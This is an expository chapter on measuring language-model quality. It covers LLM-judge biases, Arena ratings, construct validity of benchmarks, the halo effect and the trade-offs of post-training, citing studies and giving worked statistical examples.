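How high a judge's kappa should be depends on how well people agree with each other, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes comparing the two as standard practice. For *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers each compared 400 pairs of chatbot responses and agreed on 66.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.48. A judge with a kappa of 0.48 on such material does about as well as another person.

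*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest check of this kind, covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. It reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses that experts compared, corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. The correction for chance alone can't explain so large a gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people had called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them, so the two figures probably cover different pairs.

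They also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. Testers therefore need to check a judge again before using it on a new kind of task, even if it agreed with people on another.

### Order and length

Some judges favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Testers can detect this by asking for each verdict twice and swapping the responses the second time. Lukassen and colleagues did this with seven judges, and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt again without swapping. After that subtraction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the two older judges, it changed 21 and 37 in 100.

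Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from current judges, but two studies of summaries contradict this. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries, seeing each pair in both orders. They picked the same position both times for 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge. Choosing at random would give 50%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, and the model favoured the second summary in 794 of them. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues measured only a small position bias in the same model.

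The difference may be due to how close the comparisons are. Lukassen and colleagues also tested judges that return a probability instead of text. Across most of their bias tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts that these judges had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Two summaries of the same article are often about equally good, so their order is more likely to affect the result. The same applies to two leading models with similar abilities, which is the comparison that leaderboard readers care about.

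Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with reliability above 0.95. But over both orders, Qwen chose one position in about 69% of comparisons and Gemini in about 63%, where an unbiased judge would choose it in 50%. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the bias but discards information. In Awuni and colleagues' study of older open models, 55% of the pairs became ties.

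Earlier judges tended to prefer longer responses, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Length may still affect verdicts, because a judge that marks down padding and rewards completeness could easily show no overall correlation. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down a good response after the researchers padded it, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded responses and a Claude model preferred the shorter ones, but all five preferred the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete.

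### A judge's own style

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank its own author gave it with the average rank the other seven models gave it. Because both ranks were for the same answer, a model was not counted as favoring itself just because its answers were good.

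All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This slightly overstates the bias, because each of the other judges also pushed rival answers down by promoting its own. If every model promoted its own answer equally, the true figure would be about 1.07 places (1.22 × 7/8). The bias was slightly weaker when the judges were shown who wrote each answer.

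Judges may favour related models too. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of older open models and found that a judge supported responses from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. The more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mostly because Qwen's responses were better than Yi's. When each is compared with other judges instead, both have a bias of 7.6 points.

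Familiar wording may explain part of this. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%.

A model can also prefer its own answer because it makes the same mistake twice. If it has learned the wrong dose of a medicine, it will write that dose and later mark it correct, however the answer is worded. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly wrong answer from another model. Ansari and colleagues' method doesn't make this distinction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after allowing for quality, but those judges rated selections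 that models had made, which may leave less room for a preference about wording.

### One benchmark, two judges

In April 2025, OpenAI published two sets of results for the same models on MultiChallenge, the benchmark of long conversations. It used the benchmark's standard judge, GPT-4o, for one set and the reasoning model o3-mini for the other:

| Model tested | GPT-4o as judge | o3-mini as judge |
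|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% |

Changing the judge cut GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o from 10.5 points to 6.3 and reversed the order of the two smallest models. With 273 conversations, the 95% margin of error on either lead would be about 8 points if the two models' results were independent. GPT-4.1's lead exceeds that margin only with the first judge. The true margin is probably narrower because both models faced the same conversations, but the choice of judge still affects how convincing the improvement looks.

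OpenAI said that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores model responses" and that a reasoning model graded much more accurately on the samples OpenAI inspected, but it gave no figures for this inspection. It kept the GPT-4o scores for consistency with the public leaderboard and used them in its headline comparison.

When o3-mini replaced GPT-4o as the grader, GPT-4o's score rose 12.1 points and GPT-4.1's rose 7.9, so self-preference doesn't explain the change. If o3-mini's grades were more accurate, GPT-4o had underrated its own responses more than GPT-4.1's.

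When GPT-5 came out four months later, OpenAI reported only its score with o3-mini as the judge, 69.6%. That is 23.4 points higher than GPT-4.1's score from the same judge. Comparing it with GPT-4.1's headline score of 38.3%, which came from a different judge, would give a gain of 31.3 points.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Independent evidence supports OpenAI's choice of judge. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well models judge whether a response meets a single criterion. The researchers took requests and rubrics from existing instruction-following benchmarks, generated new responses with openly available models, and had four models judge the responses. They dropped the cases on which all four agreed immediately. Cases on which the four agreed only after considering the criterion separately became the easy set, with 2,034 judgments. If the four still disagreed,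 two reasoning models reviewed their arguments, and the 1,452 cases on which those two agreed became the hard set.

These are some of the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that were not, so guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
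| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o scored 56%, little better than guessing, and o3-mini did much better. But the set consists of cases that several models had disagreed about, so GPT-4o's score is a poor guide to its accuracy on an ordinary rubric. o3's first place is also weaker evidence of its accuracy, because o3 was one of the two models that decided the right answers. In a sample of 160 cases, people agreed with those answers 85% of the time, so even a perfect judge might not score much higher than that.

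A grader's accuracy also depends on how many criteria it judges per request. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 was right 82% of the time when it judged one criterion per request, but only 70% when it judged the whole list at once. Without reasoning, the figures were 75% and 63%. Judging one criterion at a time takes 21 requests per response on a benchmark with 21 criteria per prompt.

Judges agree more when they assess each criterion separately and use reasoning. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same responses from one small model. When the judges assessed the whole list of criteria at once without reasoning, the model scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as judge and 80% with GPT-4o. With separate criteria and reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. GPT-4o was the most lenient judge in this study but had been stricter than o3-mini on MultiChallenge, so a tester can't correct its scores by adding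 or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Stories and ideas

Judging creativity leaves more room for disagreement than checking a criterion. In August 2026, Tutone and colleagues compared three ways of assessing 200 short stories. Reddit users had written half of them, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the rest. The researchers collected 441 sets of ratings from 115 people, who didn't know which stories came from models. They also calculated seven automatic measures and had Llama 3.3 70B judge the stories.

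The automatic measures correlated weakly with people's ratings. The Creativity Index, which looks for matching text on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with ratings of the stories' creativity. Most of the other correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2.

The model judge did badly too. It gave every story by a model full marks for creativity, so its scores couldn't show which of those stories was best. It gave stories by people an average of 4.90 out of 5. Human readers gave the two groups 3.27 and 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the human stories, the judge's marks for surprise had almost no relation to readers' marks (a rank correlation of 0.01). The correlation was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which depends more on visible detail.

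Tutone and colleagues call the Llama judge's preference for model-written stories self-preference, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories. The judge may instead favor features common to text from many models. They used only this judge, which is now an old model, so newer judges may do better.

The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Each story had only about two, so its average rating is noisy, which lowers every correlation. If the ratings of any two readers had a correlation of 0.3, correcting for this noise would raise the Creativity Index's correlation from 0.07 to only about 0.10, which is still weak. Translation is another problem. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Readers who chose the Italian versions were partly rating a model's prose, which may have hidden some of the difference between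 the two groups.

Models' ratings agreed more closely with people's in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, July 2026). People wrote 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water, and three trained people and six models rated all of them. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the trained raters' average, and individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. Short practical ideas are probably easier to judge than stories, and the three trained raters provided a steadier standard than two casual readers.

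The same study found a reason for some of the remaining disagreement. Lyu and colleagues showed descriptions of 15 products to 1,195 people and to the models. Some descriptions had an extra sentence about the product's context, such as its brand, its market or how fashionable it was. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average but hardly changed the models'.

Whether this counts against the models depends on what the tester wants to measure. A company choosing a product to sell may care that customers find a famous brand's idea more creative. Someone who wants to rate the idea itself would prefer a grader that ignores the brand. In that case, a low correlation with human ratings would partly reflect the people's bias.

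### From votes to ratings

Developers can also ask the public. On LM Arena, now called Arena, users vote without knowing which models wrote the two responses. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. On the usual chess-style scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, *R*:

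P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Software finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win about 64% of the votes between them. With a 200-point lead it should win 76%, and with a 10-point lead only 51%. Conversely, 64 wins in 100 votes imply a gap of about 100 points.

Chess federations instead use Elo ratings, which they update after every game because players improve and decline. A fixed version of a model doesn't change. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that fitting all the votes together converges on the true ratings, if such ratings exist, while updating one vote at a time does not.

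Small gaps between models' ratings mean little. In an example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, OpenAI's o3 is rated 1079 and a version of GPT-4o is rated 1078, but the 95% interval for each extends nearly 7 points either way. Even if the one-point gap were real, o3 would win only about 50.2% of votes between the two.

Developers can also benefit from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers testing models privately on the site and reporting only some of the scores. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a rating about as uncertain as o3's, and publishes only the highest rating. That rating will be about 5 points too high on average.

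### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer a response because it is long or has neat headings. To correct for this, LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, added response length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to its statistical model. Each feature gets a weight, just as each language model gets a rating. For example, if model A leads model B by 100 points and its longer responses account for 40 of them, A's corrected lead is 60 points, so it should win about 59% of votes when both responses are equally long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time, since users may dislike waiting.

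The correction can remove too much. Some responses are longer because they contain more useful information, and it's impossible to tell these from padded responses using votes alone. Similarly, if a user asks for a bulleted list, including one is part of following the instruction. The correction can also remove too little, because it covers only features that a program can count, so a confident tone or a flattering first sentence still affects the corrected rating.

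### What a category of votes isolates

A ranking for "creative writing" or "instruction following" uses only votes on requests of that kind, so a model's strength in programming can't directly raise its creative-writing rating. But voters in every category still pick the response they prefer overall. Someone who asked for a 50-word story may choose the better story even if it has 70 words, and if the request is categorized as instruction following, that vote raises the winner's rating there. In the creative-writing category, a voter may reject an original story because it got a lamp's battery life wrong.

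These votes therefore mix the qualities that the categories seem to separate, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the creative-writing ranking closely follows the overall one. Voters also can't penalise repetition across stories when they see only one story from each model. A user who asks for a story about a bicycle lamp has no way of knowing that, in fourteen out of twenty stories from one of the models, a woman goes out into a power cut.

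## Why the three qualities are hard to measure separately

A voter who picks the better of two stories judges all their qualities at once. Separate tests of reliability, creativity and instruction-following improve on this only if their scores depend on different things. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way to check whether they do.

### Two methods for each quality

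In Campbell and Fiske's test, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates all the scores. Scores for the same trait from two different methods should correlate. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for two different traits from the same method, because otherwise the scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

Suppose a tester scores 50 models on the three qualities, first with programs and then with a model judge. For reliability, a program counts the tasks that a model solves in all of five runs. For creativity, it measures how much the model's stories differ from existing text, and for instruction-following it counts the constraints the model meets. The judge reads the same responses and marks each quality out of ten. These correlations are invented:

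| | Reliability, program | Creativity, program | Instructions, program | Reliability, judge | Creativity, judge | Instructions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, program | 0.90 | | | | | |
| Creativity, program | 0.15 | 0.80 | | | | |
| Instructions, program | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | | | |
| Reliability, judge | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 | | |
| Creativity, judge | 0.40 | **0.30** | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | |
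| Instructions, judge | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.65** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The diagonal gives each measure's test reliability, which is the correlation between its scores when the tester repeats the test. The bold numbers are the correlations between the two methods' scores for the same quality. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies this approach to ergonomics, lists the usual rules for reading such a table.

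The bold numbers should be well above zero. The one for creativity is only 0.30, and noise doesn't explain it. With test reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, the two creativity measures could have correlated at up to 0.75 (the square root of 0.80 × 0.70).

Each bold number should also be higher than the other program-judge correlations in its row and column. Reliability and instruction-following meet this requirement, but creativity does not, because the judge's creativity marks correlate more closely with the program's scores for instruction-following (0.45) than with its scores for creativity (0.30).

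Finally, the bold numbers should be higher than the correlations between different qualities under one method. The judge's marks fail this test for all three qualities, since its marks for different qualities correlate at 0.75 to 0.80. If the qualities were that closely related, the programs' scores should also correlate strongly, but they correlate at only 0.15 to 0.50. The judge's three marks probably all reflect one general impression. A developer who published only those marks could therefore report an improvement in each quality when the evidence supports only a single improvement.

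### The same test on real benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, refusal of harmful requests, social bias and other concepts, but none of the three qualities in OpenAI's claim. The researchers excluded eight benchmarks with unusable results, then correlated the models' rankings on each pair of remaining benchmarks.

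Benchmarks of reasoning often agreed with benchmarks of knowledge as closely as they agreed with each other. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers also estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each made two benchmarks rank models similarly. With three formats (multiple choice, free text with exact match, and free text with a model judge), sharing a format had twice the effect of sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between model judges and everything else, sharing a concept no longer made rankings more similar. The exact split is uncertain because several of the refusal tests use a model judge, so format and concept overlap.

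They also found benchmarks that seem to measure a different quality from the one they are labeled as measuring. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes the question "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

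Scores for some concepts did diverge. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they scored higher on refusing harmful requests but lower on answering harmless ones, a difference that averaging the two scores would hide.

### General ability

A model that is better at most things usually scores higher on tests of all three qualities. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores.

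One factor usually accounts for most of the variation in models' test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that it accounted for 66% across 12 tests. The share was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), whose method could detect up to three factors, and 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which studied leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks, and those benchmarks all cover knowledge, mathematics, science or programming.

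*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, including IFBench and a version of τ-bench but no test of creativity. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Its correlation was 0.86 with IFBench and 0.82 with τ-bench, which, when squared, means it accounts for 74% of the variation in IFBench scores and 67% in τ-bench scores. The rest is measurement noise and whatever is specific to following instructions or serving customers. Creativity scores can also follow general ability. For example, EQ-Bench's story ratings have a correlation of 0.77 with scores on an academic exam.

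Test scores can correlate even when the tests measure different things. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. The correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that model size affects benchmark scores in a similar way, and that the dominant factor in those scores is largely a proxy for size. To find out whether two qualities are separate, testers should therefore compare models of similar general ability or remove the effect of general ability statistically. Desai and colleagues did neither, but suggest the statistical method for future work.

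*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, including IFEval. In its statistical model, the result on each test item depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor but hardly any change in the IFEval factor (−0.08). Instruction tuning was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a small fall in the general factor. So part of the IFEval score is separate from general ability, and that part depends much more on training than on size.

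### IFBench against the general index

Instruction-following scores can also differ from general ability among the leading models. In May 2026, Ai2 published IFBench results alongside scores on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's general ranking:

| Model | Intelligence Index | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 73.9% |
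| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | between 54.3% and 58.6% |

Grok 4.20 led IFBench with 82.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 15 points lower than GPT-5.4 on IFBench, although the two had the same index score. With 300 prompts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points between equally good models. IFBench was also part of the index at the time, which should have made the two rankings more alike.

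The high correlation between IFBench and the general factor is compatible with these results because the 156 models in that analysis ranged from weak to strong, while the models in this table are all strong. If general ability varies only a fifth as much among leading models as among all 156, a correlation of 0.86 in the whole group falls to about 0.32 among the leading models.

ComplexIF, the benchmark with a program-checked half and a rubric half, shows a similar effect. The rankings on the two halves have a correlation of 0.92 across all 14 models, but only 0.50 among the five commercial models. General ability can hide the differences between two tests unless the models being compared are about equally able.

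Claude's low scores may mean that instruction-following is a separate ability that Claude models have less of, or that IFBench measures a narrower skill that some developers train for and others don't. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers invest heavily in training for programming and tool use, and that this training rarely improves instruction-following. Models from the same family also scored alike. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku was within about four points of Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 77.2%, almost the same as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that the scores depend on how each company trains its models, but it doesn't show whether that training produces a broad ability or a narrow skill.

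On ComplexIF, a test of instruction-following, Claude Opus 4.6 was far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the constraints taken from IFBench but ahead of it on the rubric tasks. Opus had an advantage on the rubric tasks because it was used both to select them and as one of the judges. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used to select the tasks, also rose from sixth place on the constraints to third on the rubric tasks.

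Claude's low scores seem to be good evidence that it is worse at following unusual constraints that a program can check, but only weak evidence that it is worse at following instructions in general.

### One mistake in three scores

The definitions of the three qualities overlap, so a single mistake can lower all three scores, even with good graders. Creative output has to suit the request as well as be new, so a story that ignores the request doesn't qualify. Reliability means giving acceptable results, and a response that breaks an instruction may be unacceptable.

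Suppose a model writes twenty catalogue stories for the bicycle shop, and five of them exceed the 50-word limit. Its score for instruction-following is 75%. If the tester counts the long stories as failures, its success rate, which measures reliability, is also 75%. If the judge gives every story 6 out of 10 for creativity but the tester changes the long ones to 0, the average is 4.5. The developer then trains the model to count words better, and all twenty stories stay within the limit. The three scores rise to 100%, 100% and 6. The developer could truthfully report gains in reliability, creativity and instruction-following, although the model has only learned to keep to a word limit.

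The three qualities overlap in existing tests. Lech Mazur's story benchmark and EQ-Bench both count following the prompt towards their creative writing scores, and Rabanser and colleagues treat compliance with rules as part of reliability.

A tester can reduce the overlap by deciding in advance which one score each kind of failure will affect. For creativity, the tester could mark only the stories that meet the requirements, but this can favour a model that often fails to meet them. If a model keeps to the word limit only when it writes about simple subjects, it is marked on those stories alone, while a model that keeps to the limit more often is also marked on difficult subjects. The tester should therefore report how many stories were left out and compare the models on requests where both met the requirements.

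### The halo effect

A grader who likes a response may give it higher marks for everything, including qualities unrelated to why they like it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of a man's physique, intelligence and character were more strongly correlated than seemed plausible.

High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four model judges compared responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the correlation was above 0.93. Some of the correlation may be real, since a more correct answer is often more complete too. The study had no human scores for comparison, and its judges were older models, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 32B.

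Feuer and colleagues also checked how well the marks for the five criteria explained each judge's overall verdicts. The marks left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1 32B. When the researchers converted GPT-4o mini's verdicts into chess-style ratings, the unexplained part almost disappeared. A leaderboard based on such ratings can therefore hide that a judge isn't following its rubric.

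*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-3.5's marks with those of human experts, who assessed the same summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. Most of the correlations between GPT-3.5's marks for different qualities were clearly higher than those between the experts' marks. In some cases, GPT-3.5's marks for one quality matched the experts' marks for a different quality better than the experts' marks for the same quality, and so failed Campbell and Fiske's test.

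The researchers then damaged good texts in 18 ways, each meant to affect only certain qualities. For example, one version added spelling mistakes, which should lower the mark for grammar but not for factual accuracy. Even GPT-4 confused some of the qualities. A tester could check the three qualities in OpenAI's claim the same way. If the judge marks Ruth's story twice, once with the correct thirty hours and once with forty, the creativity mark should stay the same.

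People show the halo effect too, and perhaps more strongly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 school essays. The study measured halo as the correlation that remained between an essay's separate marks after allowing for the quality of the essay and the harshness of the marker. In the planned comparison, which used different essays for people and models, the models seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and marking scheme, the result reversed:

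| | Model judges (median) | First human marker | Second human marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. But the check is a fairer comparison than the original, and it gives no reason to think that replacing model judges with people would remove the problem.

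Marking each criterion in a separate request helps more. It reduced the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests in its main tests. Some halo remains because the judge still sees the whole response each time and can form the same general impression of it.

### When improving one quality changes another

A correlation between two qualities across models doesn't show how those qualities change when a developer modifies one model. Larger models may do better on both, even if a particular kind of training raises one and lowers the other.

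Post-training can reduce the variety of a model's output. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared two post-training methods, imitating example responses and learning from human preferences. Learning from human preferences worked better on unfamiliar requests but produced much less varied output.

Later results suggest that some of the lost variety is only a change in models' default behavior. Changing the prompt made the most common idea less frequent in Schaeffer and colleagues' test and made GPT-6 Luna's imagined creatures much stranger. Neither experiment compared a model before and after post-training, so they don't show how much of the lost variety a prompt can restore. But because the prompt affected the results in both, testers should measure variety with and without a request for it.

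Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence less accurate. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the probability the model gave to its chosen answers on a multiple-choice test with how often those answers were right. The average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, or from less than one percentage point to about seven. The same post-training improved GPT-4's results on tests of factuality, so whether it made the model more reliable depends on which part of reliability the tester measures.

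This loss doesn't seem inevitable. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in newer models, all of which had gone through post-training. But their agents stated a percentage after each task, while OpenAI used the probability the model assigned to an answer letter, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed as well. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues found that training models to write long chains of reasoning often made them worse at following instructions, especially when their output got longer. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six open reasoning models, and all of them followed instructions less well in their reasoning than in their final answers. It did not compare models before and after reasoning training, so it can't show that the training caused this gap, and most users care more about the final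 answer than the reasoning.

More recently, turning on reasoning considerably raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the half of ComplexIF that is checked by programs. Both scores come from the same trained model, so training it to reason could still have weakened its instruction-following, with the use of reasoning then more than making up for the loss.

Tuning models to follow instructions may also affect their reasoning. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the tuning associated with higher scores on the IFEval factor was also associated with a fall of 1.03 in the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The effect on MuSR was much less stable, with a reliability of 0.47 on their scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.99 for the effect on IFEval. The models also came from many developers who differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

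The best-known claim of a trade-off is the title of a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared older and newer models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided answering. The larger ones with more post-training gave right answers more often, but also gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and people checking them frequently missed the errors. The newer models were more reliable in another respect, because they were less sensitive to how a question was worded. The title is fair if reliability means not presenting false answers as true, but it is too broad to describe everything the study measured.

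Models released since then don't follow a simple trend. The top score on AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, rose sharply between November 2025 and October 2026, so the best models have become more accurate without a matching rise in wrong answers. But in June 2026, models still differed greatly in how often they gave a wrong answer when they didn't have the right one. This suggests that developers can make a model more capable without making it guess more, though not all do.

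### Steady quality and varied content

Reliability and creativity can apply to different features of a response, so they don't have to conflict, even though one calls for the same result every time and the other for different results. The bicycle shop's owner wants every story to give the right battery life and stay under 50 words, but wants the plots to differ.

A tester can measure both from one set of repeated runs. Suppose three models each write twenty stories for the same request. The tester first checks which stories meet the requirements, and then groups the acceptable ones by plot. These results are invented:

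| | Acceptable stories | Plots among them | Chance that five stories are all acceptable | Chance that two acceptable stories have different plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 20 of 20 | One | 100% | 0% |
| Model G | 20 of 20 | Ten, each used twice | 100% | 95% |
| Model H | 12 of 20 | Twelve | 5% | 100% |

The fourth column is pass^5, estimated from the twenty runs. For Model H it is C(12, 5)/C(20, 5), or 792/15,504. The last column shows how many of the possible pairs of acceptable stories have different plots. Model G's twenty stories make 190 pairs, ten of which share a plot, so 180 differ.

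Model G is as dependable as Model F and almost as varied as Model H. A score that rewarded identical output would rank Model F above Model G, and one that measured only variety would rank Model H first. With both columns, the owner can see that Model G is the best choice.

Counting only acceptable stories prevents a model from getting credit for variety by writing nonsense. Comparing pairs is fairer than counting plots, since a model with more acceptable stories has more chances to add a new plot. Neither column measures how good the stories are. To measure that, the tester should score each acceptable story and report how much the scores vary as well as their average, because a model could write one excellent story and nineteen dull ones.

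A grader's opinion of one quality can influence their scores for another, which is called the halo effect. To prevent this, the grader who groups similar plots shouldn't see the marks for quality, and a program should check the word limit. The tester also needs many different requests, since a model may produce ten different plots for a bicycle lamp and only one for a saddle.

All the figures should come from the same runs at the same temperature. Otherwise a developer could measure reliability at temperature 0, where a model's stories barely differ, and variety at 1.5, where many of them break the rules. Both scores would be high, but no customer could get both at a single setting.

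## What developers publish when they say a model has improved

When developers announce a new model, they usually publish a table of test scores along with their claims about it. The scores can be impressive without any of them measuring creativity or instruction-following, though readers may still take them as evidence for the claims.

### Exams as evidence for GPT-4

In its launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI immediately followed the claim about reliability, creativity and nuanced instructions with results from exams designed for people. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of 26 languages than GPT-3.5 did in English.

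These results are good evidence that GPT-4 knew more and reasoned better, but they don't test the three claims. OpenAI had more direct evidence on reliability. GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests meant to provoke errors, and it also did better on TruthfulQA, a public test that pairs questions with tempting falsehoods. Both cover factual accuracy, which is only one part of reliability.

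OpenAI gave less evidence on instruction-following. It explained that developers could now set the model's style and task in a system message, admitted that GPT-4 didn't follow these settings perfectly, and invited people to try it. It published no measure of creativity, only samples such as the *Cinderella* sentence. Tomorrow's World Today then reprinted the *Cinderella* request under the heading "More Creative" and presented it as a creative task that the chatbot had completed successfully.

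### OpenAI's internal test of instruction-following

Two years later, OpenAI had many more numbers for instruction-following. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI reported results on several public benchmarks and on a private test that it had built from developers' feedback. The private test has six categories:

- Format: the model has to answer in a given format, such as XML.
- Negative instructions: it has to avoid something, such as telling the user to contact support.
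- Ordered instructions: it has to do things in sequence, such as asking for a name and then for an email address.
- Content: it has to include certain information, such as the amount of protein in a nutrition plan.
- Ranking: it has to sort its output, for example by population.
- Overconfidence: it has to say "I don't know", or something similar, when the information isn't available.

The last category overlaps with reliability, so a model that learned to guess less would improve on both.

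Each category has easy, medium and hard prompts. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1's gains over GPT-4o were mostly on the hard ones, which is what the 2023 claim about a threshold of complexity predicts. But OpenAI's results table gives only the scores for hard prompts, so readers can't check how the gap changes with difficulty.

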